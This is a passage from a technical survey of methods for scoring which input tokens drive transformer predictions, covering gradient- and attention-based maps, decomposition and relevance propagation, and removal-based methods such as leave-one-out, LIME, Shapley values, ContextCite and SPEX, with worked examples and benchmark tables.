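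Hou and Castanon tested the method on a 12-layer RoBERTa by revealing or hiding tokens in order of rank and tracking the model's accuracy. Accuracy should be high when the top tokens are visible and low when they are hidden.

| Method | Film reviews, revealed | Film reviews, hidden | News topics, revealed | News topics, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
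| Best middle layer, mapped back | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Random ranking | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same model and the same kind of score. On film reviews, the integrated gradients came from a larger version of RoBERTa. Hou and Castanon also used the test itself to pick the best layers, which were layer 7 for film reviews and layer 6 for news. Someone with a new task would need to run a similar test first to know which layer to use.

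### Grad-SAM

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, score attention weights instead of vectors. The standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a single text produces 144 tables of attention weights. One backward pass gives the gradient of the class logit for every weight in every table. The score of token i is:

score_i = average of A_ij · ReLU(G_ij) over all layers, heads and positions j

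A_ij is the attention weight from position j to position i, and G_ij is the gradient of the logit with respect to that weight. A token scores highly if other positions attend to it strongly and increasing those weights would raise the logit.

The ReLU matters because most attention weights are tiny, and many of these have negative gradients. For example, a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5 contributes 0.30 to a token's total. A hundred weights of 0.01 with gradients of −0.4 contribute −0.40, which would bring the total to −0.10. The ReLU sets the negative gradients to zero, which preserves the 0.30 but also hides any token that counted against the class.

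Barkan and colleagues tested the ranking by masking all but the top-ranked tokens and running BERT again. They kept 20% of the tokens in news articles and 30% in film reviews. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Ranking used to choose the tokens | News topics | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 0.942 | 0.957 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.837 |
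| All gradients | 0.792 | 0.715 |
| Attention × all gradients | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| Positive gradients | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Attention × positive gradients (Grad-SAM) | 0.921 | 0.949 |

The classifier performed almost as well with only a fifth of each article. Dropping the negative gradients produced most of the improvement, and multiplying by the attention weights added only 0.010 and 0.003. When the top 20% was masked instead, the better method depended on the dataset. On short film reviews, accuracy fell by 19.5 points with Grad-SAM and 16.5 points with attention from the special token whose final vector BERT uses for classification. On news topics, the drops were 14.0 and 17.7 points, so attention did better.

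Grad-SAM doesn't solve the mixing problem. It treats an attention weight in the twelfth layer as evidence about token i, although the vector at position i contains information from many tokens by then. Its gradients also describe changes that can't happen in the model, because attention weights must sum to 1 and raising one lowers others.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan designed Grad-ELLM for models that write text. It makes one map for each generated token, with that token's logit as the target. To predict the next token, the model uses the vector at the last position, which has drawn on earlier positions in every layer. In one attention step, the last position receives:

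o = Σ_i λ_i · v_i

where λ_i is the attention weight for position i, and v_i is its value vector, the information that position i passes on. The method takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each number, or channel, in o:

w_c = ∂logit / ∂o_c

It then scores each position by how far its share of o pushes the logit upward:

H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c · λ_i · v_ic)

Finally, it combines these scores across several layers and rescales them. The method closely resembles Grad-CAM, with the channel weights w_c playing the same role and the value vectors replacing the feature maps. The gradients don't need to be averaged because they all come from one position.

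Huang and Chan change one more thing. A model computes attention weights by measuring the similarity s_i between the last position and each earlier one, then applying softmax, which tends to give nearly all the weight to a few positions. Grad-ELLM uses a softer version that runs evenly from 0 to 1:

λ_i = (s_i − smallest s) / (largest s − smallest s)

Suppose three tokens have similarities of 4, 2 and 0, the channel weights are (2, −1), and the value vectors are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

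| Token | Channel weights × value vector | Softmax weight | Score with softmax | Softened weight | Score when softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.867 | 1.73 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 0.117 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | −2 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Softening raises the second token from 7% of the top score to 25%. Huang and Chan argue that this reveals tokens similar to the ones the model attended to, which probably carry similar information. But the model didn't use the softened weights. When Huang and Chan deleted tokens from Llama's input in order of rank, the original weights scored better than the softened ones, 0.2841 against 0.2692. On Mistral the two were almost equal.

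In tests that randomly blanked token embeddings, with probabilities based on the tokens' scores, Grad-ELLM had the highest average of nine methods when high-scoring tokens were more likely to be blanked. Its lead was clear on one model (0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT) and negligible on the other (0.520 against 0.517). When high-scoring tokens were more likely to be kept, it did slightly worse than raw attention from the last layer. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using whichever number did best in these tests. Grad-ELLM takes 0.32 seconds per film review on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.63 for gradient × input and 6.45 for integrated gradients.

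In one example, a review contained "very little positive", and Grad-ELLM ranked the whole phrase in its top 10% of tokens, while other methods tended to pick "positive" or a word near it. That makes the explanation more plausible, though not necessarily more faithful. Like Grad-SAM, Grad-ELLM credits positions, so if "not" affects the output only by changing the vector at "good" in an early layer, a map made from later layers will credit "good".

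### One name for more than a hundred maps

Each of these methods keeps a different part of Grad-CAM, and methods for images vary in the same way. Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers apply Grad-CAM to these models and identifies six places in a single transformer layer that could stand in for a feature map, including the vectors before attention, the attention weights and the output of the feedforward step. The gradients can come from the patches or from the special classification token. Combined with the choice of layer, these options give one standard model well over 100 possible "Grad-CAM" maps.

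For a photograph of a terrier, some of these maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the last layer could be nearly blank because only the classification token's final vector reaches the classifier. The final vectors of the patches can't affect the logit, so their gradients are zero. For the same reason, if a language model predicts the next token from the last position, applying Grad-CAM to the output of its final layer gives every earlier position a score of zero.

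Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or adopted one from earlier work, and 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Those 26 used 13 distinct methods. A paper that reports only that it "used Grad-CAM" on a transformer therefore doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce its heatmap, and its authors could have picked the most convincing map without realising that they were making a choice. A usable description includes the layer, the numbers scored, the target, the treatment of special tokens and the way the scores were combined.

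#### Why SMOE Scale does not carry over

SMOE Scale would be attractive for long texts because it needs no backward pass, but its formula assumes a convolutional network. It takes the logarithm of each channel's value relative to the mean, which works because ReLU has removed all negative values. The vectors that pass between transformer layers contain both positive and negative values. If a position has the values 3, −1, 2 and −4, their mean is zero and the logarithms are undefined, even though every channel is active. Using absolute values would make the formula computable, but strong evidence for and against an answer would then look the same.

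SMOE Scale also combines maps from several scales as the grid shrinks from fine to coarse. A standard language model has no such scales because it keeps one vector per token from the first layer to the last. SMOE Scale's formula also contains no target, so it would rank the input tokens the same way for every possible next token. Adapting the method to text would require replacing its main components and testing the result from scratch.

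### Are attention weights explanations?

Attention weights seem to offer a much simpler way to score tokens. The model already computes one for each input position, and they show which positions the model drew on, so researchers have long displayed them as heatmaps.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention heatmaps are trustworthy. They used LSTMs, which read text word by word, with a single attention step at the end. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

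Attention and gradients agreed only weakly. Their rank correlation averaged 0.37 on long film reviews. On a task that sorted messages into hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Attention also matched the effect of removing single words less well than gradients did.

Changing the attention weights often had little effect on the prediction. In one negative review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a different set of weights that favoured "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed this prediction by a median of only 0.006.

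In a comparison especially relevant to transformers, they replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately before attention. Attention's correlation with gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews and from about 0.1 to 0.65 on the hockey and baseball messages. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the LSTM mixing information across words. Its vector for "was" contains information about neighbouring words, so a model can attend to "was" and still get the information from "waste".

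#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. They argued that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so substituting weights by hand for a single review doesn't show that the model could have worked that way. They also pointed out that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. A long film review supplies about 179 weights that combine into one number, so many combinations can be expected to give the same result.

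"Attention Is Not Not Explanation" tested whether the models needed attention by fixing every attention weight at the same value. The F1 score on news topics fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights could hardly matter for that model. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute there.

Another experiment took the attention weights from an LSTM and gave them to a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation.

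| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. Weights from a model trained to make similar predictions with different attention were much worse on three of the four tasks. This suggests that the LSTM's attention identifies informative words. The experiment doesn't show whether the LSTM itself relied on those words, because it measures their value to a different network.

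The argument from alternative weights has also been hard to extend to other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train models with misleading attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training method that had worked for classification did not produce different attention patterns.

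Bastings and Filippova found that people who use attention as an explanation often don't state what they want it to explain. Usually the goal is to show a model developer which input tokens mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods were designed for that purpose, while attention happens to produce one weight per token. Bastings and Filippova concluded that there was no compelling reason to use attention for this.

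#### Recent tests

Raw attention has ranked tokens better in recent tests than this history would suggest. In the reading-comprehension test by Jantsch and colleagues, attention from the last position, averaged over the layers, scored 72.40, well ahead of integrated gradients. Average attention was the best method in the half of the test that blanked the top-ranked tokens. In this task, the answer is usually in one short span of text, and the model has to use that span to produce it.

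But a high attention weight doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered a logit, and the weights at a given position are the same whichever next token we want to explain. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a particular word with cases where it used the word anyway. Where the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The weights showed where the model got its information but didn't explain why the outcomes differed.

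In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) compared attention with saliency scores in models that transcribe and translate speech. Attention accounted for about 50% of the importance that the saliency method assigned to the audio. They then repeated the comparison on the vectors that attention draws on, which removes the effect of earlier mixing. Attention still accounted for only 52–75% at best, so mixing does not fully explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from error in the saliency scores, which are estimates.

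Attention also gives no single ranking. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, list the options. One can average the heads, multiply them or pick one, do the same with the layers, and then extract a score for each token in one of four ways. With H heads per layer and M layers, this gives (2 + H) × (2 + M) × 4 rankings, or 784 for the standard BERT. They compute them all and keep the one that does best when tokens are removed one at a time. They report that the result competes with leading methods, but it depends heavily on token removal, and someone who has the compute to remove every token could simply rank tokens by the effect of removing them.

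### Following contributions through every layer

The remaining methods account for mixing by tracking where the information at each position came from. The simplest is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. A transformer layer adds the information a position gathers through attention to the vector already there, so rollout first combines each layer's attention weights with a share for the position itself. It then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers.

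Suppose a text has two tokens and the model has two layers. In the first layer, position 1 keeps only its own information, and position 2 takes 0.4 from position 1 and 0.6 from itself. In the second layer, position 2 takes 0.2 from position 1 and 0.8 from itself. The shares of the final vector at position 2 are:

token 1 = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

token 2 = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The last layer alone would suggest 0.2 and 0.8, and would put the tokens in the wrong order.

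Rollout treats an attention weight as the share of information passed from one position to another, which can be badly wrong because it ignores the length of the value vectors. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, more than five times as long. Rollout also ignores the feedforward steps and, like raw attention, its scores are not specific to a target output.

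#### GlobEnc and DecompX

GlobEnc, introduced in 2022, replaces attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that move between positions. It also accounts for other parts of the layer, such as the information a position carries over from the previous layer, and then combines the layers as rollout does. This corrects the error in the last example. But length has no direction, so two contributions that cancel out, such as (3, 0) and (−3, 0), both count as large.

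DecompX, from 2023, keeps the vectors themselves. It splits the vector at each position into one part per input token and carries all the parts forward to the output. Suppose the final vector is (2, 1), made up of (3, 0) from "film" and (−1, 1) from "unwatchable", and the weights for the class are (1, 2). Then:

film = 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3

unwatchable = −1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 1

logit = 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4

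The contributions are signed, specific to a class, and add up to that class's logit. The method has to approximate nonlinear steps, because their output for a sum of parts isn't the sum of their outputs for each part. For a text of 1,000 tokens, it also has to track up to a million vectors in every layer, because each of the 1,000 positions has up to 1,000 parts.

#### Relevance propagation

Working backward from one target takes less computation because each position needs only one running result. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the target's value and, at each operation, divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit receives contributions of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 8, it passes back 6 and 2. This continues back to the embeddings, where each token's relevance is its score.

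DeepLIFT is closely related. If a nonlinear unit outputs zero when its input is zero, dividing its output by its input gives the same slope as DeepLIFT with a zero reference.

Attention is harder to handle because softmax turns two inputs of zero into outputs of 0.5 each, so relevance can't be divided in proportion to the inputs. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts relevance propagation to transformers and approximates softmax linearly around the actual input. The approximation is stable, but its constant term absorbs some of the relevance, so the token scores no longer add up exactly to the target.

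#### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch and colleagues use the same approximation for softmax in Layer-wise Target Propagation, which carries t, the direction that raises the chosen token's logit, back to the embeddings. At each layer, it adds to t the directions that would have the same effect by way of the feedforward step and then the attention step. Each position therefore ends up with its own version of t, and its score is:

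score_i = x_i · t_i

Scoring tokens in a transformer is difficult mainly because transformers multiply computed numbers together. In many current models, each unit of the feedforward step multiplies a value by a gate that controls how much of it gets through. If the gate is 2 and the value is 3, the output is 6. Gradient × input credits both factors with 6, for a total of 12. Layer-wise Target Propagation gives each factor half that credit, or 3, so the total matches the output. In attention, it gives half the credit to the information that moved and half to the comparison that determined where it came from. Jantsch and colleagues tried other splits and found that token rankings were best when the information received 50–70% of the credit.

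The table adds other methods and tasks from their test on Llama-3.1-8B. Higher scores are better. DePass, a 2025 method, carries forward a separate part for each token, as DecompX does.

| Method | Recalling facts | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Average attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
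| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Rollout did much worse than a plain average of the same attention weights, and worse than chance on fact recall. Multiplying inaccurate shares through dozens of layers seems to compound the errors. The new method's lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, and small on reading comprehension. The new method took 129 seconds on the reading-comprehension examples, compared with 5,452 for DePass.

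Its scores are still approximate. Their total differed from the logit by 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. Because the target is a single logit, the method also misses tokens that helped an answer only by lowering the logits of other answers. A contrastive target would capture the tokens that lowered the logit of a chosen alternative.

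## Scoring tokens by removing them

Gradients and attention weights come from runs with every token present. A more direct method is to remove a token, run the model again and record how the target changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out scoring, or occlusion.

For generated text, the analyst keeps the original response and measures how likely the model finds it with and without the token:

score_i = log P(response | full prompt) − log P(response | prompt without token i)

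If removing a token lowers the log-probability of a response from −4 to −7, the token scores 3, meaning the response became about 20 times less likely. A negative score means the response became more likely without the token. Scoring a prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 forward passes and no backward passes, since the model only rescores the original response.

### Measuring the change in every possible output

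When the target is the whole distribution of possible outputs, the score can be the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, and removing a token changes both to 0.5:

KL = 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

This is the average of the leave-one-out scores for "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely each answer was before the token was removed. It measures how much the output changed but not which answer the token made more likely.

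*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) applied this score to longer outputs by sampling continuations from the full prompt and averaging over them. The paper mainly studied garbled prompts that an algorithm had written to imitate ordinary ones. In both kinds of prompt, one token had a very large effect and most of the others had almost none. For "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed.", the final full stop scored 17.82, "Bob" 1.07 and "picture" 0.94.

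The full stop scores highest because without it the model is likely to continue the sentence instead of starting a new one, which makes nearly all the original continuations improbable. In the models without instruction training, punctuation was the most common type of top-ranked token. This ranking is accurate, but it doesn't help much to explain why the story later mentioned a particular character. For that question, the log-probability of the character's name would be a better target. Melamed and colleagues tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, so influence may be less concentrated in larger ones.

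### Removing several tokens at once

Leave-one-out scoring misses redundant evidence, as in the review with two damning words, either of which was enough for the full score. Similarly, when a long prompt states a fact twice, removing either statement doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

#### LIME

LIME, introduced in 2016, instead fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for many copies of the text, each missing a random subset of tokens:

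target ≈ b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + …

Here v_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fit emphasizes copies that closely resemble the original, and the fitted weight w_i is token i's score.

For the two damning words, with all four possible copies weighted equally, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5·v1 + 0.5·v2:

| Words present | Actual score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |
| Only the first | 1 | 0.75 |
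| Only the second | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Each word now scores 0.5. But the formula is wrong by 0.25 in every row, because a sum of separate weights can't express "either word is enough". The analyst can see how serious this error is by testing the formula on copies held back from the fit.

#### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A token's Shapley value is the change in the target when that token is added, averaged across every possible order of adding the tokens.

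Suppose the "negative" logit for "not good" is 0 with neither word, 1 with "not" alone, −2 with "good" alone and 3 with both.

| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 1 − 0 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| "good" first | 3 − (−2) = 5 | −2 − 0 = −2 |
| Average | 3 | 0 |

The Shapley values add up to 3, the full change in the logit from neither word to both. The leave-one-out scores are 5 for "not" and 2 for "good", which add up to 7. The Shapley value of "good" is zero even though the word has a large effect on the logit, because it lowers the logit on its own and raises it by the same amount after "not".

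A text of 20 tokens has over a million subsets, so computing exact Shapley values is impractical for most prompts. SHAP, a family of methods from 2017, estimates them from a sample of subsets. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which SHAP scores predicted the effect of removing tokens at random less accurately than a constant guess. Shapley values aren't designed to make that prediction, but the result suggests that adding up SHAP scores is an unreliable way to predict the effect of removing a group of tokens.

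### What to put in the gap

Deleting a word can leave text unlike anything the model saw in training. The output may then change because the sentence is broken rather than because the word's meaning mattered. Huang and Chan describe this as a weakness of tests that delete tokens, and it applies equally to scores computed by deletion.

Each replacement has its own drawbacks:

| Replacement | What it does | Main drawback |
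|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Closes the gap and moves later tokens forward | Often breaks the grammar |
| Mask token | Marks the position as unknown | Most models that write text never learned one |
| Zero vector | Keeps the position but blanks the embedding | Matches no real token |
| Attention mask | Stops other positions from drawing on the token | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Plausible substitute | Keeps the text natural | May carry the same information |

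The last drawback is that a substitute with a similar meaning can hide a word's influence. If a program replaces "unwatchable" with "dreadful", a review classifier will probably give the same answer, so "unwatchable" will score close to zero even if the classifier relied on it. Replacement measures the effect of using this word instead of the substitute, while deletion measures the effect of having a word there at all.

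#### ReAGent

*ReAGent* (2024) scores the input to models that write text by replacing some of the tokens with plausible substitutes, which RoBERTa predicts for those positions. It measures how far the probability of the next token falls and updates the scores of the replaced tokens. It repeats this until it finds a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve the prediction.

With RoBERTa's substitutes, this took 244 steps on average on a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters, compared with 2,154 with random words of the same part of speech and 4,041 with completely random tokens. The evidence that natural substitutes also make the scores more faithful is weaker. In a test that removed high-scoring tokens, random replacements did better, scoring 5.578 against 2.269. In a test that kept those tokens, RoBERTa's substitutes did slightly better, scoring 2.358 against 1.95. On a larger GPT-2,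 random replacements did better in both tests.

#### Averaging over every substitute

Shilpika and colleagues' probability-based method, which averages over every possible substitute, can also show which token would have worked better. They gave a small Llama model a prompt labelled "Passage" and "Question" that asked when the Cassini space probe was launched, and got a muddled reply. The second half of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement was "entence", as in "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model clearly answered 1997.

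The drawback is that the model must run once for every vocabulary entry at each prompt token, and vocabularies often have more than 100,000 entries. Shilpika and colleagues suggest including only the most likely replacements, but they have not yet tested this.

#### Value zeroing

Value zeroing, which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes a token's information inside the model instead of editing the text. In one layer, it sets the token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged and recomputes the vectors at the other positions. The score is the change in each vector's direction, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors.

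Suppose a position gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each, and their value vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the rest of the layer, the output is (1.5, 0.5). Zeroing the first token leaves (0, 0.5), a cosine distance of 0.68 from the original output. Zeroing the second leaves (1.5, 0), a distance of 0.05, even though the attention weights are equal.

When an analyst deletes a token, the model can shift its attention to other tokens and perhaps recover the same information from them. Value zeroing prevents this within the layer by keeping the attention weights fixed, so it measures the loss of the content the model was using. But it measures changes in vectors, not in a chosen logit, and the layers' scores still have to be combined into one ranking. It also takes many forward passes, which Huang and Chan consider computationally heavy.

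### Methods for long contexts

Language models often answer questions from long documents. Removing each token in turn from a 50,000-token report would take 50,001 runs, including one on the full text, so methods for this setting usually score sentences or paragraphs instead. The altered text is also more natural, because a document that is missing a sentence usually still reads as a document.

#### ContextCite

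Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted the idea behind LIME to this problem. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make 32 or more copies, deleting each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Measure the probability p of the original response given each copy, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
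4. Fit a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero.

In one example, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. Ordinary fitting can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but the penalty makes it possible when only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues checked this condition on summaries and answers to questions, and found that few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more.

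The ContextCite paper compares the method with leave-one-out scoring, average attention, gradient norms and similarity in meaning, using two language models and three datasets. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all of them at finding influential sentences. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

The method is meant to find the text that caused a statement, whether or not that text supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should score highly even though it contradicts the statement. The method can miss the effects of combinations because its formula only adds up separate weights.

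#### AttriBoT

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, kept leave-one-out scoring and made it faster in three ways.

The first technique reuses calculations. Removing the 40th sentence doesn't change the model's internal results for the first 39, so the program can store those results instead of recomputing them. This saves about half the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times faster in practice.

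They also remove whole paragraphs before testing single sentences. Suppose a document has 10 paragraphs of five sentences each. The program removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the two with the highest scores and then tests only their 10 sentences, in a context a fifth as long. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, the correlation between paragraph scores and these sums was 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

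Running a smaller model on the large model's response saves the most computation. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. The small model can also pick the best candidates, so that the large model rescores only those.

Together, these techniques made scoring more than 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT matched ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation. But they defined accuracy as agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite isn't designed to reproduce. A method can do very well on that measure and still assign a score of zero to both copies of a repeated fact.

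#### Learning from past removals

AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does the removals once, in advance. It uses the results to learn how far each attention head can predict the effect of removing a token. Afterwards, it scores any new prompt with a weighted sum:

score of a token = Σ (learned weight of head × attention from that head)

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response then took less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per response, so AT2 uses less compute in total after about 2,000 responses.

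Its scores were about as accurate as those from a ContextCite-style fit with many removals, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. It could also trace an answer back to a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts. Training on general examples worked about as well as training on the task itself. The results support a narrower use of attention than the heatmaps people used to display. Some attention heads indicate what a removal would change, but removals are needed to identify those heads.

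#### Finding combinations

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scores combinations of tokens as well as single tokens. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words together.

With 100 words there are 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, so testing them all is impractical. SPEX assumes only a few combinations matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to mask so that each important combination leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs. The method scales to about 1,000 inputs. On long texts, it predicted the effects of random masking up to 20% better than methods that score inputs separately.

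Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model. They gave it a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP scored the two occurrences of "trolley" as the most harmful. SPEX found a harmful combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle instead of the version in the prompt. Rewording those parts of the prompt would help check this.

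SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* reduces this to about a tenth by using another regularity, which is that when a combination of three words matters, smaller combinations of the same words usually matter too. Butler and colleagues train a set of small decision trees to predict the model's outputs on masked text, then read the important combinations from the trees. Trees suit this pattern because they build up combinations one word at a time.

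Part of the evidence for SPEX is that the combinations it finds on HotpotQA match the sentences that people marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators listed these sentences without indicating how they combine. A match therefore shows that SPEX found relevant text, but doesn't confirm the combinations, which are its main advantage over simpler methods.

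### Scoring closed models

Leave-one-out scoring, LIME, Shapley values, ContextCite and SPEX need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can work on models whose weights are secret. Value zeroing, AT2 and AttriBoT's reuse of stored calculations need access to the model's internals.

In practice, "outputs" usually means probabilities. Most of these methods need the probability of a fixed response under an altered prompt. A company's interface may report probabilities only for text the model has just written, or may not report them at all. One solution is to ask for a one-word answer and use the probability of that word, much as Kang and colleagues used the logit of "true".

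If the interface returns only text, the analyst can run each altered prompt many times and count how often the answer appears. With 100 runs and a true probability of 0.5, the estimate has a standard error of 0.05, so a change of 0.02 from removing a token would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The method is also slow, since scoring 1,000 tokens would take about 100,000 calls.

Another option is to score the closed model's response with an open model. But the high correlations Liu and colleagues found were between models of the same family, so they don't show that this would work for models from different companies.

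Shilpika and colleagues note that rounding on graphics cards can produce slightly different log-probabilities for identical runs, so the order of tokens with scores very close to zero means little.

### What it costs

Removal methods take more passes than gradient methods, but they use less memory because they need no backward pass. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, measured this trade-off on models that describe images. Their method adds image regions one at a time, choosing the region that best supports the caption when visible and most weakens it when hidden. On LLaVA-1.5, it took 258 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory per image, compared with 15 seconds and 37 gigabytes for a method based on class activation maps. Their method also ranked the regions more faithfully. The number of runs it needs grows with the square of the number of regions,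 and 64 regions take 2,080 runs.

The table assumes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, divided into 50 sentences and 10 paragraphs of equal length, with one fixed response as the target. The analyst chooses the numbers of steps, subsets and orders, and 5,000 subsets may be too few for LIME to estimate 1,000 weights reliably. AttriBoT's figure is for removing paragraphs first and keeping two, without a smaller model. The runs on altered prompts are independent, so a computer with enough memory can do many at once.

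| Method | What it scores | Forward passes | Backward passes | Needs the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Tokens | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Tokens | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Average attention | Tokens | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| AT2, after 64,000 training passes | Tokens | 1 or fewer | 0 | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | Tokens | 1,001 | 0 | No |
| LIME, 5,000 subsets | Tokens | 5,000 | 0 | No |
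| Shapley values, 100 random orders | Tokens | About 100,000 | 0 | No |
| Average over a vocabulary of 128,000 | Tokens | About 128 million | 0 | No |
| Leave-one-out | Sentences | 51 | 0 | No |
| ContextCite | Sentences | 32 | 0 | No |
| AttriBoT, paragraphs first | Sentences | 22, half of them on a fifth of the text | 0 | No |
| ProxySPEX | Sentences and their combinations | About 560 to 2,260 | 0 | No |

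## Testing whether a ranking is faithful

A scoring method will rank the tokens of any text for any model, even a broken one, and a bad ranking can look as sensible as a good one. Researchers therefore test scoring methods on the model itself. Scrambling the model's weights is easy and shows whether the scores depend on what the model learned. Planting a cue that decides the label takes some training but shows whether a method finds evidence that certainly mattered. Deleting the top-ranked tokens needs no preparation and works on the real task, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

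### Scrambling the model

If a model loses what it has learned, an explanation of its predictions should change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea, both for image classifiers.

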